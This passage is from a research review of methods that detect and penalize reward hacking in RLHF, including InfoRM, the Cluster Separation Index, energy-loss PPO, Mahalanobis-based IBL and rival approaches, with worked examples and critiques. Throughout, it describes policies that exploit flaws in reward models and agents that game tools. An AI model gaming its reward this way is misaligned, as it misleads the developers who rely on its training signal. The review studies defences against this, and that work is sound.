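The dialogue tests were also fairly mild. In an extended version of the paper, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) report the same Anthropic figures under what they call a "low hacking-risk setting", with two helpful prompts for every harmless one during reinforcement learning. When they used equal numbers of each, they found that InfoRM still allowed some reward hacking on the harmless prompts.

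None of the models had more than 7 billion parameters, and Miao and colleagues leave much larger ones to future work. They also found that GPT-4's judgments depend on the wording of its instructions. They chose the wording that had agreed best with human judges in earlier research, but any GPT-4 bias toward a certain length or style would still affect all the results in the table.

### The Cluster Separation Index

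InfoRM's representation can also be used to detect reward hacking during training. Miao and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of typical faults, such as excessive caution, missing the user's intention and meaningless repetition, and asked it to identify hacked answers. They then plotted the answers in InfoRM's latent space, where each answer's representation is a point. On each of sixteen datasets, most hacked answers lay far from the SFT model's answers.

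The Cluster Separation Index (CSI) measures this pattern. A standard algorithm called DBSCAN groups the policy's answers into clusters of nearby points, without needing the number of clusters in advance. Each cluster's score is its number of answers multiplied by the straight-line distance from its centre to the nearest answer from the SFT model. The CSI is the sum of these scores.

Suppose 95 of 100 answers form a cluster at a distance of 0.1 from the nearest SFT answer, and the other five form a second cluster at a distance of 4. The CSI is 95 × 0.1 + 5 × 4 = 9.5 + 20 = 29.5. If all 100 were in the first cluster, it would be 10. A small group of distant answers can dominate the index. Because the index is a sum, it also grows with the number of answers, so comparisons make sense only between tests of the same size.

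DBSCAN does not assign isolated points to any cluster and gives them all the same label. The published pseudocode appears to treat that label as another cluster. If so, strange answers scattered on opposite sides of the normal ones could have an average position close to the normal answers, and the index would miss them.

When Miao and colleagues trained a policy with a standard reward model on Anthropic-Helpful, the CSI jumped between 600 and 700 training steps and stayed high, and outliers appeared in InfoRM's latent space at the same time. With InfoRM as the reward model, the CSI stayed much lower. The first result is more useful because it means a developer could use InfoRM to monitor a policy that trains on a different reward model. The developer would still need to look for outliers in InfoRM's latent space, because answers are more scattered in a standard reward model's space and an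 outlier there is not necessarily a hacked answer.

The low CSI under InfoRM is weaker evidence, because the same model supplies both the reward and the measurement. An answer that exploits a fault in InfoRM may look normal in InfoRM's own latent space. GPT-4 also both judges which policy gives better answers and decides which answers count as hacked, so if it overlooks a kind of hacking, neither test will reveal it.

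In 2025 Miao and colleagues also found that straight-line distance, which the CSI uses, did not clearly separate hacked answers from normal ones in the case they examined, and they replaced the CSI with another measure.

The 2024 paper includes a rule for stopping training automatically. At each check, the program compares the latest change in the CSI with the average of all earlier changes, and stops training if the latest is more than ten times as large. If the average change has been 2, for example, a change of 21 ends the run. The rule suits the sudden jump seen with the standard reward model, but hacking that developed gradually might never trigger it. The warning is also delayed, because at each check the policy has to answer a set of test prompts and InfoRM has to process the answers.

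## Work since 2025 on detecting and penalizing reward hacking during training

Stopping training early prevents further reward hacking but also ends any useful learning. In 2025 Tao and his co-authors published two papers on penalties that let training continue. All six InfoRM authors worked on one paper and five worked on the other, with Tao as last author on both. Each penalty lowers the reward when an answer produces internal signals in a model that are abnormal compared with those for the SFT model's answers. The KL penalty discourages any unfamiliar wording, whereas a penalty based on internal signals might leave the policy freer to find better answers.

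### Energy loss in the final layer

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each word, every layer receives a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and passes on a changed version. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, define the energy of a hidden state as its L1 norm, which is the sum of its numbers with any minus signs ignored. A layer's energy loss is then

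energy of the hidden state that enters − energy of the hidden state that leaves

If (3, −2, 1) enters a layer and (2, −1, 1) leaves it, the energy falls from 6 to 4, so the loss is 2. An answer's energy loss is the average of this loss over all its words.

In the paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Miao and colleagues trained four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for dialogue and for summarization. In every case, energy loss in the final layer rose during PPO, largely because the outgoing hidden state shrank. It rose most in answers that GPT-4 had labelled as hacked. Patterns in earlier layers were less consistent.

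Two human experts checked GPT-4's labels on 200 randomly chosen dialogue answers and agreed with 97.5% of them, though high agreement is easier to reach if most of the answers were normal. GPT-4 could not reliably spot hacked summaries, so Miao and colleagues used outliers in InfoRM's latent space to label the summaries, and the experts agreed with 95% of those labels.

Why should a smaller hidden state go with worse answers? Miao and colleagues argue that hacked answers depend less on the question. Six paragraphs on salmonella would do almost as well for a question about chicken as for one about eggs. They offer a theorem that puts a ceiling on the mutual information between the question *X* and the answer *Y*:

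I(*X*; *Y*) ≤ (average of (energy loss + α)²) / 2σ² + ln √(2πσ²)

Here σ is a positive constant, and α is the average energy leaving the layer minus the average energy entering it. When an answer's energy loss is below −α, increasing that energy loss shrinks the squared term and lowers the upper bound. Above −α, further increases raise the bound, and Miao and colleagues leave open what happens in that range.

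The theorem gives the method little support. Its condition holds for answers with below-average energy loss, because −α is defined as the average energy loss, but hacked answers have the highest energy loss. The proof also contains a step that doesn't hold in general. Suppose the incoming energy is 100 half the time and 200 the other half, and the layer always removes 10. The energy loss is then always 10, α is −10 and the average square is 0. The proof requires that average to be at least as large as the variance of the outgoing energy, which is 2,500. A second theorem in the paper avoids this step by using only the outgoing energy, but it relies on the same earlier steps. Also, a lower upper limit on relevance doesn't necessarily mean lower relevance.

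Miao and colleagues' measurements are better evidence. They compared each answer's perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is to predict, with and without the question. If the question reduces the perplexity from 40 to 10, the answer's dependence on it is (40 − 10) / 40 = 0.75. If the question makes no difference, the dependence is 0. In three models, answers with excessive energy loss depended less on the question. This correlation doesn't show that energy loss causes the drift.

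Their method, energy loss-aware PPO (EPPO), changes the reward to

reward model's score − η × |SFT model's energy loss − policy's energy loss|

with both energy losses taken on the same prompt. The best value of η for dialogue was 35, so a departure of 0.1 in either direction costs 3.5 points. The SFT values can be computed once and stored. Because the penalty reads the policy and not the reward model, developers can use it with any reward model, including InfoRM.

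With Llama3-8B on Anthropic-Helpful, GPT-4 rated EPPO better than ordinary PPO in 76% of comparisons, tied in 17% and worse in 7%. Against PPO with a KL penalty, EPPO won 59%, tied 30% and lost 11%. Against InfoRM, it won 40%, tied 39% and lost 21%. EPPO combined with InfoRM also beat InfoRM alone, with 46% wins, 37% ties and 17% losses. On AlpacaFarm and the Reddit summaries, EPPO beat the KL penalty at all five weights tried, so the result didn't depend on one badly chosen weight. But with Mistral-7B on Anthropic-Harmless, EPPO and the KL penalty performed about equally, with EPPO winning 36%, tying 30% and losing 34%.

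The appendix compares GPT-4's judgments with those of human experts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in case the results reflect GPT-4's own preferences. On AlpacaFarm, two experts who did not know which method had produced each answer favoured EPPO over the KL penalty by 49/32/19, compared with 50/27/23 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 51/29/20 for GPT-4. On the Reddit summaries, the experts favoured EPPO by 51/29/20. These checks used only Llama3-8B and compared EPPO only with penalties on KL or length, so nobody checked its lead over InfoRM in this way.

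*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) offers some outside support for examining the policy's internal states. It describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies. It also reports that eight answers that exploited reward models had noticeably different hidden states from eight normal ones. Its method passes the policy's hidden states to the reward model so that the reward can adapt as the policy changes. The idea is related to energy loss, but the paper does not test energy loss itself.

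### Mahalanobis distance and the IBL penalty

The October 2025 extension of InfoRM looks for abnormal answers in the reward model's latent space instead. The Cluster Separation Index had used straight-line distance there, which treats all directions alike. Miao and colleagues replaced it with Mahalanobis distance, which measures each departure relative to how much the SFT model's answers normally vary in that direction:

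squared distance = (*s* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*s* − μ)

In this formula, *s* is the answer's representation, and μ and Σ are the average and covariance matrix of the SFT answers' representations. The covariance matrix shows how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together.

For example, a latent space might have two uncorrelated dimensions in which the SFT answers have a mean of 0 and variances of 1 and 0.04. Scaled by variance, the squared distance from the centre to an answer at (1, 1) is 1²/1 + 1²/0.04 = 26. For an answer at (3, 0) it is only 3²/1 = 9, although that answer is more than twice as far away in a straight line (3 against 1.41). SFT answers vary much less in the second dimension, so a move of the same size is more suspicious there than in the first.

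If the SFT answers follow a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution, only 1% of them would have a squared Mahalanobis distance above 9.21, so that value can serve as the threshold. The test then flags (1, 1) but not (3, 0), which falls just below the threshold. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of the policy's answers that the test flags, so 12 flagged answers out of 100 give an MOP of 0.12. Unlike the Cluster Separation Index, MOP doesn't grow with the number of answers.

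Real representations are not exactly Gaussian, so Miao and colleagues discard SFT answers far from the centre before running the test, which brings the remaining ones closer to Gaussian. This also lowers the measured variation among SFT answers, so the test will flag more of the policy's answers.

The penalty, Information Bottleneck Latent (IBL) regularization, lowers every answer's reward by γ times the answer's Mahalanobis distance, with no threshold. At γ = 0.1, the best value in the experiments, the answer at (1, 1) loses 0.1 × √26, or 0.51, and the one at (3, 0) loses 0.3. A policy can therefore use new words freely if InfoRM gives them a familiar representation. But an answer that is unusual because it is better than anything the SFT model writes could also lose a lot of reward.

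Miao and colleagues justify IBL by proving it equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on the lowest reward compatible with the evidence instead of the best estimate. Suppose an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features. If the answers in the comparison data hardly differ in one feature, the data provide little evidence about that feature's weight. An answer with a lot of that feature might deserve a far lower score than the estimate, so the pessimistic method deducts a lot. The deduction that gives the lowest possible score is proportional to Mahalanobis distance.

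The proof needs strong assumptions. It requires the score to be a weighted sum, but InfoRM computes it with a small neural network. It also requires the two answers in each comparison to be independent samples from the SFT model, but they respond to the same prompt and come from Anthropic's collection. The derivation gives a distance from zero, while Miao and colleagues measure distance from the SFT average. The result explains why such a penalty is reasonable, but "equivalent" is too strong a word for the system they trained.

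### Results on four models

Miao and colleagues looked for outliers on fifteen datasets with each of four models (Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B). Across all of them, answers that GPT-4 labelled as hacked had larger Mahalanobis distances. They compared methods on fewer datasets, using four sets of prompts and a summarization test, again with GPT-4 as the judge. Half the training prompts concerned helpfulness and half harmlessness, a mix that makes hacking more likely.

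The table gives wins and losses in percent, and the rest are ties. "KL" stands for a standard reward model with a KL penalty.

| Model | InfoRM against KL, Harmless | InfoRM with IBL against KL, Harmless | InfoRM with IBL against InfoRM, Harmless | InfoRM with IBL against InfoRM, Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 34.9/28.4 | 42.8/16.1 | 39.2/16.3 | 28.2/24.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 25.1/27.3 | 42.1/18.8 | 43.6/17.9 | 25.8/20.8 |
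| Mistral-7B | 37.6/32.9 | 45.2/20.2 | 42.0/20.3 | 31.5/19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.7/37.8 | 33.9/27.1 | 34.8/19.6 | 31.5/28.1 |

On the harmless prompts, InfoRM alone did worse than a standard reward model with a KL penalty. With Qwen2.5-7B it won 29.7% of comparisons and lost 37.8%, and with Llama3-8B it was slightly behind. Adding IBL put it ahead with both models. IBL helped much less on the helpful prompts, where Miao and colleagues found no visible hacking left for it to remove. With Llama2-7B, InfoRM with IBL won 28.2% of comparisons against plain InfoRM and lost 24.2%.

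IBL's advantage over the KL penalty, by contrast, was larger on helpful prompts. When Miao and colleagues combined InfoRM with each penalty on Llama2-7B, IBL won 57.0% to 13.0% on helpful prompts and 30.0% to 24.2% on harmless ones. Both penalties seem to prevent hacking, but the KL penalty reduces helpfulness more. This is clear on Llama3-8B, where InfoRM beat a standard reward model on helpful prompts by 40.5% to 20.1% without a KL penalty, and by 63.1% to 12.1% when the standard model had one.

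InfoRM's gains in accuracy also look less general across the larger set of models. On TruthfulQA, it outperformed a standard reward model by about six points with Llama2-7B but by only 0.6 points with Qwen2.5-7B.

MOP stayed low whenever Miao and colleagues used IBL, but this is weak evidence that hacking had stopped, because IBL directly penalizes the distance that MOP measures. Their test of MOP with a standard reward model was more useful. MOP rose sharply late in training, and using it to decide when to stop produced a better policy than a KL penalty did.

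The extension cites the energy loss paper but doesn't compare its own method with EPPO, so the two papers don't show which penalty is better or whether using both would help.

Miao and colleagues cite two other alignment papers with Tao as last author. One, from 2024, is about reward overoptimization in diffusion models, which generate images. The other, from 2025, is about defending chatbots against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Searches under his name turn up no alignment paper from 2026, but such searches miss many papers, so he may well have published one.

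### Independent tests and rival methods

InfoRM has become a common baseline for new methods. It did worst in a test by Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. They ran InfoRM with its official settings on math problems, and performance dropped severely as the policy's answers lost the required final format. Tao and his co-authors had tested InfoRM on dialogue and summaries, where a missing format matters less.

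Yang and colleagues' own method, CausalRM, keeps the information bottleneck but divides the representation in two. The scoring head uses only the first part. Another network is trained to predict people's choices from the second part, while the encoder is trained to make those predictions fail. Information that predicts the choices should therefore end up in the first part, and irrelevant features in the second. Yang and colleagues report that CausalRM performs better than existing methods and is less sensitive to length and flattery. Still, if length predicts people's choices in the training data, training encourages the encoder to put length in the first part, and InfoRM has the same problem.

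*Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports that InfoRM, WARM and RRM all failed to stop an unwanted bias from growing during reinforcement learning. *IR³* (2026) compares InfoRM with a method that infers the rewards a trained policy has learned to pursue, separates out those linked to hacking, and retrains the policy without them. According to the paper, this method does better than InfoRM on several kinds of hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) also uses InfoRM as a baseline. Most of these comparisons, like those that favour InfoRM, come from researchers promoting their own method, who have more reason to tune it carefully than its rivals.

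Independent tests of EPPO and IBL are harder to find. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, cite both InfoRM and EPPO but tested neither. Their alternative is much simpler. It leaves the reward model alone and puts its scores through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of the policy's answer − score of a reference answer))

An answer that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.5. An answer that scores 2 points higher gets 0.88, and one that scores 4 points higher gets 0.98. The reward can't exceed 1, so pushing a flawed score to extremes adds little.

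With the small model Gemma2-2B, ordinary PPO collapsed. After one pass through the data, it won only 0.1% of comparisons with the SFT model. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the comparisons, and the win rates were adjusted for length. ODIN, which separates length from quality in the reward model, won none, while WARM won 60.7% and the sigmoid method 70.8%. Rescaling the reward by its running minimum and maximum won 67.0%, so a more complicated method ought to beat this simple one too.

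Fu and colleagues also found that raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate, but in the 2024 InfoRM experiments, a weight of 0.1 did worse than no penalty. The right weight evidently depends on the models and the data, so a comparison with "PPO with a KL penalty" in one setup may not hold in another.

Some newer training uses no learned reward model. In verifiable instruction following, a program checks whether an answer meets a stated requirement, such as a word limit, but the policy can pass the check with a poor answer. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) uses a reference model to adjust the reward and reports less hacking even without a KL penalty. IBL would need a separately trained InfoRM model in this setting, because a checking program has no latent space. EPPO could in principle work unchanged, since it needs only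 the policy and the SFT model.

The term "reward hacking" now also covers cheating by agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites work on research agents that game their use of tools. Tao and his co-authors tested EPPO and IBL only on dialogue and summarization, so their results don't show whether either penalty would reduce cheating of this kind.
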